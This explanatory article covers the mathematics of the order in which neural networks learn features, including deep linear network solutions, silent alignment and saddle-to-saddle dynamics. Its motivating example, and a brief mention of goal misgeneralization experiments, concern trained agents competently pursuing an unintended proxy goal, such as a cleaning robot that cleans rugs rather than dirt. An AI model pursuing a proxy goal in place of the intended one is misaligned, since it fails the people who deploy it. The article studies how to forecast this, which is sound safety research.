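# Predicting the order in which neural networks learn features, and whether it could forecast proxy goals

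## What does it mean to predict what a network learns first?

Learning order is the sequence in which a neural network starts to use the patterns in its training data. A network learning to recognise animals might use background colour early on and ear shape much later. For some simplified networks, researchers can calculate this sequence in advance from statistics of the data. AI safety researchers are interested in these calculations because training data often contain an easy pattern that correlates with the one the designers care about, and the designers want to know which one the network will learn.

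A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) divides a learning system into four parts: the architecture (the formula that contains the weights), the data, the task and the learning rule. The task is defined by a loss, a number that grows with the network's errors. The usual learning rule is gradient descent. Each step calculates how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate sets how far the weights move. Researchers can record every weight at every step, but Simon and colleagues argue that complexity stands in the way of a theory, because a network has a great many weights and each affects how the others change.

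Training is easier to analyze if the learning rate shrinks toward zero while the number of steps grows to match. The updates then approach a smooth curve, and training becomes a differential equation in which each weight changes at a rate equal to minus the slope of the loss. This limit is called gradient flow, and time in it is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013) starts from this limit to analyze networks with purely linear units. A solvable model is a training setup whose equation has a solution we can write down, or that reduces to a few equations.

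### The simplest solvable case

Take a "network" with two inputs, two weights and no hidden layer. It outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the correct answer is a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ for some fixed numbers a₁ and a₂. The inputs average zero and are uncorrelated. The first has variance 4 and the second variance 1, so the first typically swings twice as widely. With half the mean squared error as the loss, the two inputs contribute separately:

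loss = ½ [4(a₁ − w₁)² + (a₂ − w₂)²]

Differentiating the loss gives the gradient flow equations dw₁/dt = 4(a₁ − w₁) and dw₂/dt = a₂ − w₂. The gap between each weight and its target shrinks at a rate proportional to its size, so the two gaps decay as exp(−4t) and exp(−t).

| Time t | Gap left, input of variance 4 | Gap left, input of variance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 36.8% | 77.9% |
| 0.5 | 13.5% | 60.7% |
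| 1 | 1.8% | 36.8% |
| 2 | 0.03% | 13.5% |

Real gradient descent comes close to this. Fifty steps at a learning rate of 0.01 also give t = 0.5, and they leave 13.0% and 60.5%. The approximation fails at large learning rates. Above 0.5, the first weight overshoots by more at each step and training diverges.

The numbers a₁ and a₂ do not appear in the two exponentials, so the order depends only on the inputs. If the labels were replaced with those from a different linear function, the first gap would still close four times as fast. The order even depends on the inputs' units. Dividing the first input by two makes both variances equal 1, and the two gaps then close at the same rate. Standardising inputs in this way is routine, and *A Toy Model*, a set of university course notes by Grosse, uses linear regression to explain why it speeds up training.

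However, "four times as fast" refers to the fraction of each gap closed, and the absolute amounts learned depend on the labels. Suppose a₁ = 0.1 and a₂ = 1. At t = 0.5 the network has closed 86% of the first gap and 39% of the second, but the second input accounts for more of the variation in the output because a₂ is larger. A claim that a network learned one thing "first" therefore needs to specify how learning is measured.

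Inputs in real data are usually correlated, so a network learns combinations of inputs rather than each input at its own rate. Suppose two inputs each have variance 2.5 and their covariance is 1.5. The network then learns their sum at rate 4 and their difference at rate 1. The sum and difference are the modes of this dataset, the directions that the network learns independently of each other. In linear regression, the modes are the eigenvectors of the input correlation matrix and the rates are its eigenvalues. Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, derive this for any number of inputs and for noisy labels. If the training data don't vary along a mode, its eigenvalue is zero and the network's weight along it never changes. When the labels are noisy, the slowest modes that the network does learn are also the ones in which it overfits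 most if it trains for too long.

*The balance between feature learning and collapse in dynamical systems-based generative models* (2026) still uses this result, solving its one-layer model in one line with the same matrix exponential before moving on to a deeper model.

Once a network has more than one layer, the input-output correlation matrix also matters. It records how strongly each input varies with each target. Because it need not be square, it has singular vectors instead of eigenvectors, and these come in pairs of one input direction and one output direction. Each pair's singular value measures how strongly its two directions vary together. Deep linear networks, which stack several layers with no nonlinearity between them, learn these pairs from the largest singular value down, so the labels help set the order in these networks. In *Position*, Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025) point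 out that in plain regression all modes start improving at once and differ only in speed, whereas in the layered model a weak mode can stay almost unchanged until a strong one has been learned.

### Three meanings of "first"

Outside regression, people usually speak of features, a word that is hard to define. Simon and colleagues list a formal definition as an open problem. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, give a workable definition, in which a feature is the result of applying some function to the input, such as whether a sentence contains the word "cake". A network could then count as having a feature once an observer can decode it from the network's internal activity, once it starts to affect the output, or once the error it explains is gone. These moments can be far apart in training.

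Decodability is the weakest of these criteria for saying that a network has learned a feature. The standard test is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on the network's internal activity to predict the feature. Lampinen and colleagues trained a small network to report two things about a string of 32 bits: the value of one particular bit, which was easy to learn, and whether the sum of four others was odd, which was harder. A probe could read the single bit with at least 98% accuracy from a network that had not been trained at all, because the random weights preserved that information from the input. In the trained network, the share of activity tied to the single bit kept growing long after accuracy on it had peaked, most of all while the network was learning the harder feature.

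In networks that are learning something harder, probes still tend to succeed before the network does. Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, trained small transformers (the architecture behind language models) on eight tasks such as sorting and multiplication. An 85-million-parameter model learning to reverse five digits got 0% of answers right at the last checkpoint before its accuracy passed 50%, while a probe picked the correct token 77% of the time. Part of that gap comes from scoring, because the model had to get all five digits right and the probe only one at a time. But five independent guesses at 77% accuracy would all be right about 27% of the time, which is still well above 0%. Billa warns, though, that on some tasks a probe scores highly even when the network's weights are random, because the probe itself learns the task.

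The same experiments distinguish when a feature first affects the output from when the error ends. The probability that a model gave to the correct answer passed its halfway mark 3 to 15 times earlier in training than accuracy passed 50%. At that earlier point, accuracy was typically between 0 and 15%. So a skill can have developed substantially in the output probabilities while nearly all the answers are still wrong. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives a small example. The correct label is 0 or 1, and a model gives option 0 a score of zero and option 1 a score equal to the label minus two. The model always chooses option 0, but the label can be read exactly from option 1's score.

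Larger models show similar lags. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) studied six sizes of Pythia, a public family of language models with saved training checkpoints, up to 12 billion parameters. At every size, a probe could read the target variable from the model's internal activity almost perfectly by training step 1,000. The 12-billion-parameter model's own output scores began at 0.52, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and passed 0.9 only at the final checkpoint, step 143,000. Xun also pushed the internal activity along the direction the probe reads. In 43 of 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, this changed the answer no more than random pushes did.

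The models may not have been ignoring the information. On a different task, Ravulapalli and Chadha found that pushing the internal state of a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model towards the correct answer at step 8,000 repaired 239 of 298 errors, while pushing it towards the probe's guess repaired only 56. The model already responded to pushes at that point in its layers, and a poor choice of target may explain much of the difference. Still, a probe's success alone does not seem enough to establish when a network begins to use a feature. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) supports this by showing that removing internal features used only by the probe changed the probe's reading but not the model's behaviour.

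The formulas in solvable models describe the output and its remaining error, so their forecasts concern the second and third meanings. A probe that finds a "late" feature early would not refute those forecasts.

### Lazy and rich training

In the regression example, the inputs are fixed and training changes only the weights on them. A network with hidden layers also computes its own intermediate features, and training may or may not change them.

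In the lazy regime, each weight moves very slightly, but there are so many weights that the output changes a great deal. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) introduced the term for a model that behaves like its own linear approximation around the starting weights. Training such a network amounts to linear regression on a large, fixed set of random features, so the exponential decays described above still apply, with the neural tangent kernel replacing the input variances.

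In the rich regime the network's internal features change substantially during training, while in the lazy regime they stay static (Domine, Anguita and colleagues, 2025, *From Lazy to Rich*). The same architecture can learn in either regime. Simon and colleagues show a network with 200 hidden units learning to imitate one with three. When its output is multiplied by 0.1, the network must move its weights a long way to fit the data, and they grow and cluster around the three directions that matter. When the multiplier is 30, the loss also falls, but the weights hardly move. The size of the random starting weights, called the initialization scale, has a similar effect. Large weights favour lazy training and small ones favour rich training. Anyone forecasting learning order therefore has to state which regime they assume.

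### What a solvable model gives up, and what it offers

These simplifications make the models less realistic. A deep linear network can only compute linear functions of its input. A lazy network can compute complicated functions but does not learn features, and Simon and colleagues note that theories built on it often overestimate how much data a real network needs. A few special models handle both nonlinear functions and feature learning, but no general framework does. Nam and colleagues concede that nobody uses linear networks in practice and that explaining some phenomena may require nonlinear units. They would still solve the linear version first, because it shows how much of a phenomenon comes from stacking layers.

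The benefit is a forecast before training starts. In the regression example, this requires only the input variances. Nam and colleagues describe a two-layer nonlinear network that learns many separate skills, each appearing in the data with a different frequency. A solvable model, with its time scale fitted only to the first skill, closely predicted when the network learned the later ones, with more frequent skills learned earlier. Data properties seem to matter in image-generating models too, at least on synthetic toy data. Park, Okawa and Lee (2024) found in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* that a measurable property of the data, which they call concept signal, controls how fast a model learns each concept.

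In the skills example, the analysts wrote the list of skills themselves and built each one into the solvable model. But someone worried about an unintended pattern may not have it on their list.

### The practical question

Suppose a company trains a cleaning robot in simulated flats and rewards it for removing dirt. In every flat the dirt lies on a bright rug, and every rug is dirty. A robot with the proxy goal of cleaning rugs gets exactly the same reward as one that looks for dirt, so nothing in the training record distinguishes them.

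The regression model gives a crude version of the problem. Let s be +1 for a spot worth cleaning and −1 for any other. Rugs are large and bright, so the rug input is x₁ = 2s, while the dirt input is x₂ = s. The variances are 4 and 1 again, but the two inputs are now perfectly correlated. Starting from zero weights and training towards the label s, gradient flow ends at w₁ = 0.4 and w₂ = 0.2. The rug input then supplies 80% of every output on the training data, and the dirt input supplies 20%. The loss is zero, so further training doesn't change the weights. Dirt on a bare floor gives x₁ = −2 and x₂ = 1, so the output is −0.8 + 0.2 = −0.6 and the robot drives past the dirt.

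If the rug and dirt signals conflict at one spot in a hundred, the network eventually learns to rely on dirt instead, but slowly. The data then have two modes, with eigenvalues of about 4.97 and 0.03. At t = 1 the network relies on rugs almost as much as it would if the signals always agreed. The correction towards dirt is about 3% complete by then, and it reaches 90% only at roughly t = 72. The network therefore learns the proxy first and replaces it with the intended feature only if training lasts long enough, whereas with perfect agreement it would keep relying mostly on the proxy however long it trained.

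A robot that learns from reward through many nonlinear layers is far more complex than a model with two weights that learns to predict a label. Still, experiments on goal misgeneralization have produced agents that competently pursue a proxy goal in new environments. The practical question is whether researchers could have identified that proxy before training, using a calculation on the training data.

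## Why do deep linear networks learn the strongest correlation first?

A deep linear network learns the strongest modes first, whereas plain regression on inputs of equal variance learns every mode at the same speed. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli explained why in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*.

### One equation per mode

The network has a matrix W₁ from the inputs to a hidden layer and a matrix W₂ from the hidden layer to the outputs, so its output is W₂W₁x. Assume whitened inputs, meaning that the inputs are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. Let C be the input-output correlation matrix. With half the mean squared error as the loss, gradient flow gives

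dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(C − W₂W₁)

dW₂/dt = (C − W₂W₁)W₁ᵀ

The bracket is the part of the correlation that the network has not yet learned. Each matrix's rate of change also has the other matrix as a factor, because a weight in one layer affects the output only through the weights in the other. If W₂ is almost zero, W₁ barely changes, even when the error is large.

As they stand, these equations tie every weight to every other. They come apart once we rewrite them in terms of the modes of C, each with its own singular value s. Suppose the starting weights line up with these modes, so that each mode passes through its own direction in the hidden layer. Let a be the strength with which W₁ carries the mode into the hidden layer, and b the strength with which W₂ carries it out again. The modes then stop interacting, and each one obeys

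da/dt = b(s − ab)

db/dt = a(s − ab)

The difference a² − b² never changes, since a² and b² grow at exactly the same rate. Layers that start balanced, with a = b, therefore stay balanced. Write u = ab for the mode's total strength from input to output. The product rule gives

du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u) = 2u(s − u)

The network has finished learning the mode when u = s. The factor s − u is the remaining error, which also appears in regression, while the factor 2u comes from the second layer. Early in training u is tiny and s − u is close to s, so u grows like u₀ exp(2st), where u₀ is its starting value. This is compound growth at a rate proportional to s. As u approaches s the error runs out and growth levels off. The full solution is an S-shaped curve:

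u(t) = s exp(2st) / (exp(2st) − 1 + s/u₀)

Setting u = s/2 gives the time at which the network has half-learned the mode:

t = (1/2s) ln((s − u₀)/u₀)

The starting strength appears only inside a logarithm, while the singular value divides the whole expression. If all modes start equally small, the network learns the mode with the largest singular value first.

### What the second layer changes

If two modes have correlation strengths s = 3 and s = 1 and both start at u₀ = 0.001, the network learns half of the strong mode by time ln(2999)/6 ≈ 1.33 and half of the weak one by time ln(999)/2 ≈ 3.45.

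A one-layer linear network on the same data performs linear regression, with du/dt = s − u for each mode. If it starts from zero, it has learned a fraction 1 − exp(−t) of every mode by time t, regardless of the mode's singular value s.

| Time t | Two layers, s = 3 | Two layers, s = 1 | One layer, either mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 0.3% | 39% |
| 1 | 12% | 0.7% | 63% |
| 1.5 | 73% | 2% | 78% |
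| 2 | 98% | 5% | 86% |
| 3 | >99.9% | 29% | 95% |
| 4 | >99.9% | 75% | 98% |

At t = 2, the two-layer network has nearly finished learning the strong mode and has barely started on the weak one. The one-layer network never shows such a gap. Without whitening, regression would also learn modes in an order that depends on input variance. Whitening removes that effect, so all of the ordering in the table comes from depth.

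Smaller starting weights widen the gap between the modes' learning times. With u₀ at one millionth, the half-learning times become 2.49 and 6.91. Learning is slow at first because the weights start near a saddle, where the gradient almost vanishes. Large starting weights shorten this delay and weaken the ordering.

The formula is exact only for starting weights that line up with the modes, which no one would have in practice. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli therefore also simulated networks with small random starting weights. Their dataset had 32 input patterns, each paired with 1,000 output features, and they followed seven of its modes. The S-curves approximated the linear network's learning reasonably well. They were also a reasonable approximation for a network with tanh units, a common nonlinearity, but Saxe and colleagues warned that this agreement probably depends on the task.

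### Animals and plants before birds and fish

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) used this result in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* to explain why children generally learn broad categories before fine ones. Their smallest dataset has four items (canary, salmon, oak and rose) and seven properties. All four items share one property, the two animals share another, the two plants share a third, and each item has one property of its own, such as flying for the canary. Each item has its own input, so the inputs are uncorrelated.

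One mode of this dataset covers what all four items have in common, and the others distinguish animals from plants, the bird from the fish, and the tree from the flower. In the paper's scaling, the singular values are about 7.4 for the common mode, 4.8 for animals versus plants, and 2.8 for each of the two fine distinctions. With a starting strength of 0.0001, the formula predicts that these modes are half learned at times 0.76, 1.11 and 1.83, respectively. The broad distinction has a larger singular value than the fine ones because it involves more items and properties.

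The network also makes a temporary mistake that the formula predicts. Suppose 1 means yes and 0 means no. When the network has learned the common mode and the animal mode but not the bird-fish mode, it treats salmon and canaries alike, and its answer to "can a salmon fly?" rises to about 0.44. The answer falls back to 0 as the network learns the bird-fish mode. Total error falls throughout, even while this answer gets worse. Saxe and colleagues proved that a one-layer network starting from small weights never makes this kind of mistake, because each of its answers moves steadily towards the correct value.

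To show that the broad-first order isn't specific to the four-item example, the paper analyzes data generated by a branching tree. Each property starts at the root as +1 or −1 and has a small chance of flipping at every branch, so items on nearby branches end up with similar properties. The paper derives the singular values for such trees and shows that they are always larger for broad distinctions than for fine ones. If the tree splits the same way at every level, the time needed to learn a distinction grows exponentially with its depth in the tree.

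This theorem is about trees, and other data can reverse the order. If groups in the middle of the hierarchy tend to have exactly the properties that other groups there lack, the middle level can have the largest singular values, and the network then learns it first. The resemblance to children is only qualitative, because the model was compared with the general shape of children's development and was not fitted to their data.

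### Directions settle before the loss moves

The derivation assumed that the starting weights already line up with the modes. Random weights don't, but if they are small enough, training lines them up before the loss falls much. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, named this silent alignment.

In a two-layer network with a single output and whitened inputs, the output is close to zero while the weights are tiny, so the error is approximately the target. Gradient flow then amplifies the part of W₁ that points in the target's direction, by a factor that approaches exp(st), and leaves the rest of W₁ unchanged. With s = 1 and a starting strength of one millionth, that part has grown roughly 20-fold by t = 3. The output depends on the product of the two layers, so it has grown about 400-fold, but is still only 0.04% of its final size. The weights are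 therefore aligning with the target's direction while the loss has hardly changed. The loss starts to fall noticeably only as t approaches 7.

Atanasov and colleagues saw the same sequence in a nonlinear network trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s using 1,000 whitened images. They tracked the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one image changes the output on another. The kernel had aligned with the labels by about t = 50, but the loss didn't begin to move until about t = 300. So a network can learn a good deal while its loss curve is flat. Someone who infers the learning order from the loss will date each mode by when it grows, which is after the network has found its direction.

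With several modes, alignment and growth are less clearly separated. The weak modes must align before the strong ones start to grow, so 1/s for the weakest mode must be much smaller than (1/s) ln(s/u₀) for the strongest. In the example with modes at s = 3 and s = 1 and u₀ = 0.001, these values are 1 and 2.7, so the two phases overlap somewhat.

Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026), in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, analyzed networks that have to learn a very large number of modes at once. They let the numbers of inputs, hidden units and outputs grow in proportion, kept the inputs whitened, and started from random first-layer weights of scale ρ with the second layer at zero. They proved that the directions align over a time that doesn't depend on ρ, while the loss begins to fall only at times proportional to ln(1/ρ). At time c ln(1/ρ), the network has learned only the modes with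 singular values above 1/(2c). This is the same timing formula as before, but derived without assuming an aligned start. If ρ is 10⁻⁸, for example, the network learns modes with singular value 3 at about t = 3.1 and modes with singular value 1 at about t = 9.2.

In their analysis, a network is slow to separate the directions of modes with nearly equal singular values, and the distinct steps in the loss merge into a smooth decline. A forecast of which of these modes comes first is then not very useful. Forecasts also have to account for width, because a network whose hidden layer has fewer units than there are modes can learn only the strongest ones, however long it trains.

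### Inputs that are not white

Whitening is the least realistic assumption, because real inputs have unequal variances and correlate with each other. The formulas carry over with a small change in one special case, when the directions along which the inputs vary coincide with the modes of C. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* treats this case in an appendix. If the input variance along a mode is q, the equation becomes du/dt = 2u(s − qu). The final strength is s/q, but the early growth rate is still 2s.

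Here s depends on both an input's importance and its size. Suppose two uncorrelated inputs, with variances 4 and 1, each determine a separate output with a coefficient of 1. Their singular values are then 4 and 1. If both learned coefficients start at 0.001, the one for the larger input reaches half its final value at t = 0.86 and the other at t = 3.45, although both inputs matter equally to the task.

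When the input and input-output correlations don't share their directions, the modes interact and the simple solution no longer holds. *The Impact of Anisotropic Covariance Structure on the Training Dynamics and Generalization* (2026) cites earlier work suggesting that exact solutions mostly can't be found for general unwhitened data. It reduces the whole network to two variables in a restricted case, a "spiked" input distribution in which a special direction has extra variance. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) note in *Make Haste Slowly* that one can still derive a reduced set of equations when the directions differ, but these contain an extra matrix multiplication that mixes the modes.

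We can still predict the direction in which the weights first grow. While the network's output is near zero, the input correlations drop out of the gradient, leaving only C. For this reason, Martin and colleagues expect early alignment to hold without whitening, though their proofs assume whitened inputs. But without whitening, the early direction is no longer the final one. Suppose the target is x₁ + x₂, where the inputs are uncorrelated with variances 4 and 1. Their covariances with the target are also 4 and 1, so the first-layer weights initially grow in the ratio 4:1. They have to shift towards the correct ratio of 1:1 later, while the loss is already falling.

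Atanasov and colleagues derived this turn for linear networks and looked for its effects in a nonlinear one. They trained two-layer networks on 1,000 photographs from two classes of CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, after whitening the images to different degrees. The less they whitened the images, the longer the kernel's alignment kept shifting as the loss fell. The loss on raw images also fell on several timescales at once, rather than along a single S-curve. So for real data, the input-output correlation seems to predict what a network learns at the start better than it predicts when the network will have learned each feature.

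### More layers, unequal layers and earlier training

Extra layers strengthen the ordering. With three weight matrices, balanced and aligned as before, the equation for a mode is du/dt = 3u^(4/3)(s − u). If both modes again start at 0.001, the half-learning times for s = 3 and s = 1 are about 3.1 and 9.1, a gap of 6.0 compared with 2.1 for two layers. The wait also becomes far more sensitive to the starting weights. It grows with the logarithm of one over the starting scale in two-layer networks, but Atanasov and colleagues found that it grows as a power of one over the starting scale with three or more layers. Alignment time then scales in the same way, so the two phases are closer together, although in their simulations the directions still settled before the loss had halved.

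The ordering weakens if one layer starts out much stronger than the other. In that case a² + b² is large and nearly constant, so each mode approximately follows du/dt = k(s − u), with the same k for every mode. All modes then advance together, as in one-layer learning. Small differences between the layers have little effect on the ordering.

The formula assumes that all modes start about equally weak, but earlier training can break that assumption and reverse the order. In the example with s = 3 and s = 1, if a previous task has left the weak mode at a strength of 0.4, the network half-learns it at t = 0.2, long before the strong one at 1.33. Any initial strength above about 0.065 is enough for the weak mode to be half-learned first. Saxe and colleagues state that their solutions don't describe networks that already contain substantial knowledge. This seriously limits their use for fine-tuning,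 where a network that has already learned a great deal trains further on a narrower task.

### Two predictors of the same target

The learning order depends on C, and therefore on how strongly each input pattern covaries with the target, not on which predictor the designers had in mind. The network learns a proxy sooner if the proxy has larger values or is present in more of the examples. If the cleaning robot's dirt sensor returned zero in half the flats, the covariance between dirt and the label would halve, and the network would learn the intended feature more slowly for a reason unrelated to its merit.

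The theorem predicts the order in which a network learns modes, but people want to know the order in which it learns features, and the robot shows the difference. Its model has a single output, so C has one row and therefore only one mode. The rug and dirt inputs have covariances of 2 and 1 with the label, and both belong to that mode. In a fully connected two-layer network, their weights grow together in the ratio 2:1, so the network doesn't learn the rug earlier than the dirt. Because the rug's values are also twice as large, it supplies 80% of the output, exactly as in regression. The extra layer also makes little difference to how long the correction takes when rug and dirt conflict at one spot in a hundred. In an approximate solution of the balanced two-layer equations, the correction is 90% complete at roughly t = 80, compared with t = 72 for regression.

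The stronger input dominates much more when each input has its own pathway. In a diagonal linear network, the rug and the dirt each have a separate pair of weights. If the two signals agree perfectly, both pathways respond to the same shrinking error, but the rug's strength compounds twice as fast. When both strengths start at 0.001, they end training at about 0.489 for the rug and 0.022 for the dirt, and the rug supplies 98% of the output. If the designers had scaled the rug input down to ±0.5, the dirt would have supplied 98% instead.

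Jarvis and colleagues found that learning speed can also determine which of two solutions a nonlinear network learns. They trained a network of 128 ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs) on four points. A straight cut along one coordinate separated the two classes, with a gap of 2Δ between them. The other two coordinates also determined the class, but only through the exclusive-or rule, which requires a nonlinear solution. They built a linear network with switchable pathways for each solution and calculated how quickly each would learn. The ReLU network behaved like the faster one. The calculated switch came at Δ = √(2/3), or about 0.82. Below that, the network learned the exclusive-or solution even though a straight cut would still have worked.

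## Why does learning pause and then jump?

If both modes of the two-layer linear network with s = 3 and s = 1 start at a strength of one millionth, the loss begins at 5 and hardly moves until about t = 1.5. It drops to 0.5 by t = 3.5, falls only to 0.48 by t = 5, and is almost zero by t = 9. Many nonlinear networks that start from small weights also have loss curves with flat stretches (plateaus) between sudden drops, although most of them have no formula like the linear network's.

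The usual explanation is that training passes close to a series of saddles, points where the gradient is zero but some direction still leads to lower loss. Weights move slowly near each saddle and quickly between saddles. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, explain where these saddles come from and why a network tends to visit the simple ones first.

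### Narrow networks inside wide ones

When a network with one hidden unit has reached its best possible fit, its gradient is zero, even if its loss is still large. We can build a network with two hidden units by giving both the original unit's input weights and splitting its output weight 60:40 between them. The new network computes the same function, so it makes the same errors. The gradient on each output weight equals the original, and the gradients on the two sets of input weights are 60% and 40% of the original. These are all zero, so the wider network is stuck at the same function.

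Zhang and colleagues prove this for any layer whose units add up their contributions, which includes fully connected, convolutional and attention layers. Copying a unit always produces what they call an embedded fixed point. Adding a unit whose weights are all zero also produces one, provided such a unit outputs zero. In a ReLU network, the new unit's input weights can be any positive multiple of an existing unit's, and in a linear network they can be any linear combination of the existing units' input weights. Repeating the step can embed a one-unit network in a thousand-unit network.

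In the wider network these points are usually saddles, because the extra units add directions that lower the loss, which the narrow network lacked. A theorem proves this for deep linear networks. It also holds for other architectures under mild conditions, but if those conditions fail, some of the points could be local minima, where training would stop for good.

The saddles are connected by paths along which the wide network keeps behaving like a narrow one. Two units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so under gradient flow they stay identical. A unit at zero stays at zero, and two ReLU units with proportional weights stay proportional. Each such constraint defines an invariant manifold, a surface in weight space that gradient flow never leaves once it gets there. Each constraint also lowers the number of effective units (the number the architecture would need to compute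 the same function) by one.

In one round of saddle-to-saddle dynamics, the network starts near a saddle with, say, two effective units. A small deviation grows, slowly at first, and carries the weights along a surface where the network has three effective units. The loss drops as the third unit lets the network fit more of the data. The weights then approach a fixed point on that surface, which is a saddle of the full network, and the next plateau begins. The process ends when the network has enough effective units to fit the data.

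"Simple" therefore means something different in each architecture. Linear networks learn functions of increasing rank, which is the number of modes they use. ReLU networks add kinks, where the function's slope changes. Convolutional networks add kernels, the small filters that slide across an image. Attention models add attention heads, which combine information from different positions in a sequence. The square of an input takes one unit in a network with quadratic units but many in a ReLU network, so a forecast that "the simple feature comes first" has to specify the architecture.

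### Two reasons for learning in stages

Random starting weights don't lie exactly on any of these surfaces, but Zhang and colleagues identify two mechanisms that bring them close, one for linear units and one for quadratic units.

In a linear network with tiny weights, the part of the weights along a mode with singular value s grows like exp(st). The timing formula for deep linear networks comes from this same growth. If the weights start at scale ε and the two largest singular values are s₁ and s₂, then when the top mode has grown to about 1, the rest of the weights are at about ε^(1 − s₂/s₁). For ε = 10⁻⁶ and singular values of 3 and 1, that is 0.0001, so every hidden unit's weights point in nearly the same direction and the network is close to the rank-one surface. With singular values of 3 and 2.7, it is about 0.25, so the network isn't close to the surface.

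In a quadratic network, each unit squares a weighted sum of its inputs and multiplies the result by an output weight. Linear attention, which is attention without the usual softmax normalization, behaves similarly because its key and query weights multiply each other. Near zero, the growth rate of each weight is proportional to a product of two small weights. The simplest equation of this kind is

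dv/dt = v²

Under this equation 1/v falls at a constant rate of 1, so

v(t) = 1 / (1/v₀ − t)

where v₀ is the starting value. The solution becomes infinite at t = 1/v₀. In a real network, growth stops before then because the error runs out. Compare two units that start at 0.010 and 0.008:

| Larger unit | Smaller unit if dv/dt = v² | Smaller unit if dv/dt = v |
|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
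| 0.020 | 0.013 | 0.016 |
| 0.100 | 0.029 | 0.080 |
| 1.000 | 0.038 | 0.800 |

Exponential growth preserves the ratio between the units, while squared growth raises it from 1.25 to 26. If both units start a thousand times smaller, the smaller one is only at 0.00004 when the larger one reaches 1. Squared growth therefore leaves the network with one large unit and many near zero, which is again close to a surface with one effective unit. Zhang and colleagues derive the same separation for the full quadratic equations.

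The two mechanisms set the order of learning differently. Suppose two quadratic units are growing towards different patterns, and each unit's size v follows dv/dt = sv², where s is the strength of its pattern. If the strengths are 1 and 1.2 and the units start at 0.010 and 0.008, they grow to infinity at t = 100 and t = 104, so the weaker pattern comes first. Shrinking both starting values by the same factor never changes this order. If the same two units grew exponentially at rates 1 and 1.2, they would reach a size of 1 at t = 4.6 and t = 4.0. The stronger pattern would then come first, and its lead would widen as the starting values shrank.

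In linear networks with small enough weights, the data determine the order. In quadratic networks and linear attention, the data still matter because a unit's weights turn towards strong patterns as they grow, but the random draw determines which unit grows next and affects when it does. If several patterns are equally strong, the draw presumably also determines their order. A forecast for such a network might have to give probabilities for several orders, even if the forecaster knew the data perfectly.

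The trained weights also differ. Unequal singular values produce low-rank weights, with each feature spread across every unit, whereas unequal starting weights produce sparse weights, with a few large units that each represent a different feature.

### Changing the width, the data and the starting weights

To test these mechanisms, Zhang and colleagues simulated linear networks and linear attention on data with three modes, whose strengths were proportional to 1, 2^(−κ) and 3^(−κ). Lowering κ, which brings the strengths closer together, shortened the plateaus in both models. At κ = 0, where all three strengths are equal, the linear network learned all three modes at once after its initial plateau. Linear attention still paused between stages, which is expected if the pauses come partly from unequal starting weights.

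Width, by contrast, mainly affected the attention model. Adding heads shortened its plateaus, while adding hidden units to the linear network barely changed the loss curve. With more heads, the largest starting values lie closer together, so the next head needs less time to catch up.

When the random starting weights were of intermediate size, the steps in the loss curve were hard to see, but the network still learned solutions of roughly increasing complexity. A smooth loss curve is therefore weak evidence against a learning order.

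Learning can pause and then jump even when the initial weights are large. When Zhang and colleagues started a linear network from large weights of low rank plus a little noise, the loss fell immediately and paused only later. When the starting rank was exactly what the task required, the loss fell in one exponential drop. That network ended with the low-rank weights typical of the rich regime, although researchers often take such a drop as a sign of lazy training. Being close to an invariant manifold seems to matter more than being close to a saddle.

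They also trained linear and ReLU networks with 1,000 hidden units to tell pairs of handwritten digits apart. The loss fell in two steps, and one singular value of the first-layer weights grew during each step. The pause between the steps was longer for 3 versus 5 than for 0 versus 1, consistent with the smaller governing singular value for 3 versus 5 (1.38, compared with 3.90). However, the starting weights had a standard deviation of one millionth, far below normal practice.

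The mechanism fails for tanh units. Near zero, tanh is almost linear, so the weights of all units line up in one direction, as in a linear network. But two tanh units with proportional weights can't be merged into one, because tanh(2z) is not 2 tanh(z). The rank-one arrangement is therefore not an invariant manifold, and the mechanism doesn't lead the network towards a saddle with one effective unit. In the simulation, the tanh network had a sharp first drop in loss, but the theory made no prediction about what came after it. Units that compute z·tanh(z), which is roughly quadratic near zero, did learn in stages.

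A fully connected linear network with a single output, like the one for the cleaning robot, has no intermediate saddle because it can express any solution with one hidden unit. Its loss therefore has one plateau and one drop. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work on linear networks with separate pathways for two kinds of input. In that work, the networks have an intermediate saddle, which is a solution that uses only the kind of input learned faster. If a designer stopped training on that plateau, the network would ignore the other kind entirely.

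### How much of the path has a proof?

The theorems about embedded fixed points and invariant manifolds are exact, but Zhang and colleagues describe their argument that training follows these paths as heuristic. Even a linear network with ten modes has 252 different saddles that use exactly five of them, and no general theorem identifies which one training will approach.

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (Jacot, Ged and colleagues, 2021) proves that the first jump occurs. As the starting weights shrink to zero, the network leaves the origin along the path of a network with one unit per layer and approaches a rank-one saddle. The proof requires the largest singular value of the initial gradient to be unique. The result holds with probability 1 for networks with up to three weight matrices, but is proved only with probability at least 1/2 for deeper ones, because the proof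 does not rule out that they get stuck near the origin.

For networks with L > 2 weight matrices, the wait near the origin grows like α^(−(L−2)) as the starting scale α shrinks. Cutting α from 0.01 to 0.001 makes the wait 100 times longer in a four-matrix network, but only 50% longer in a two-matrix network.

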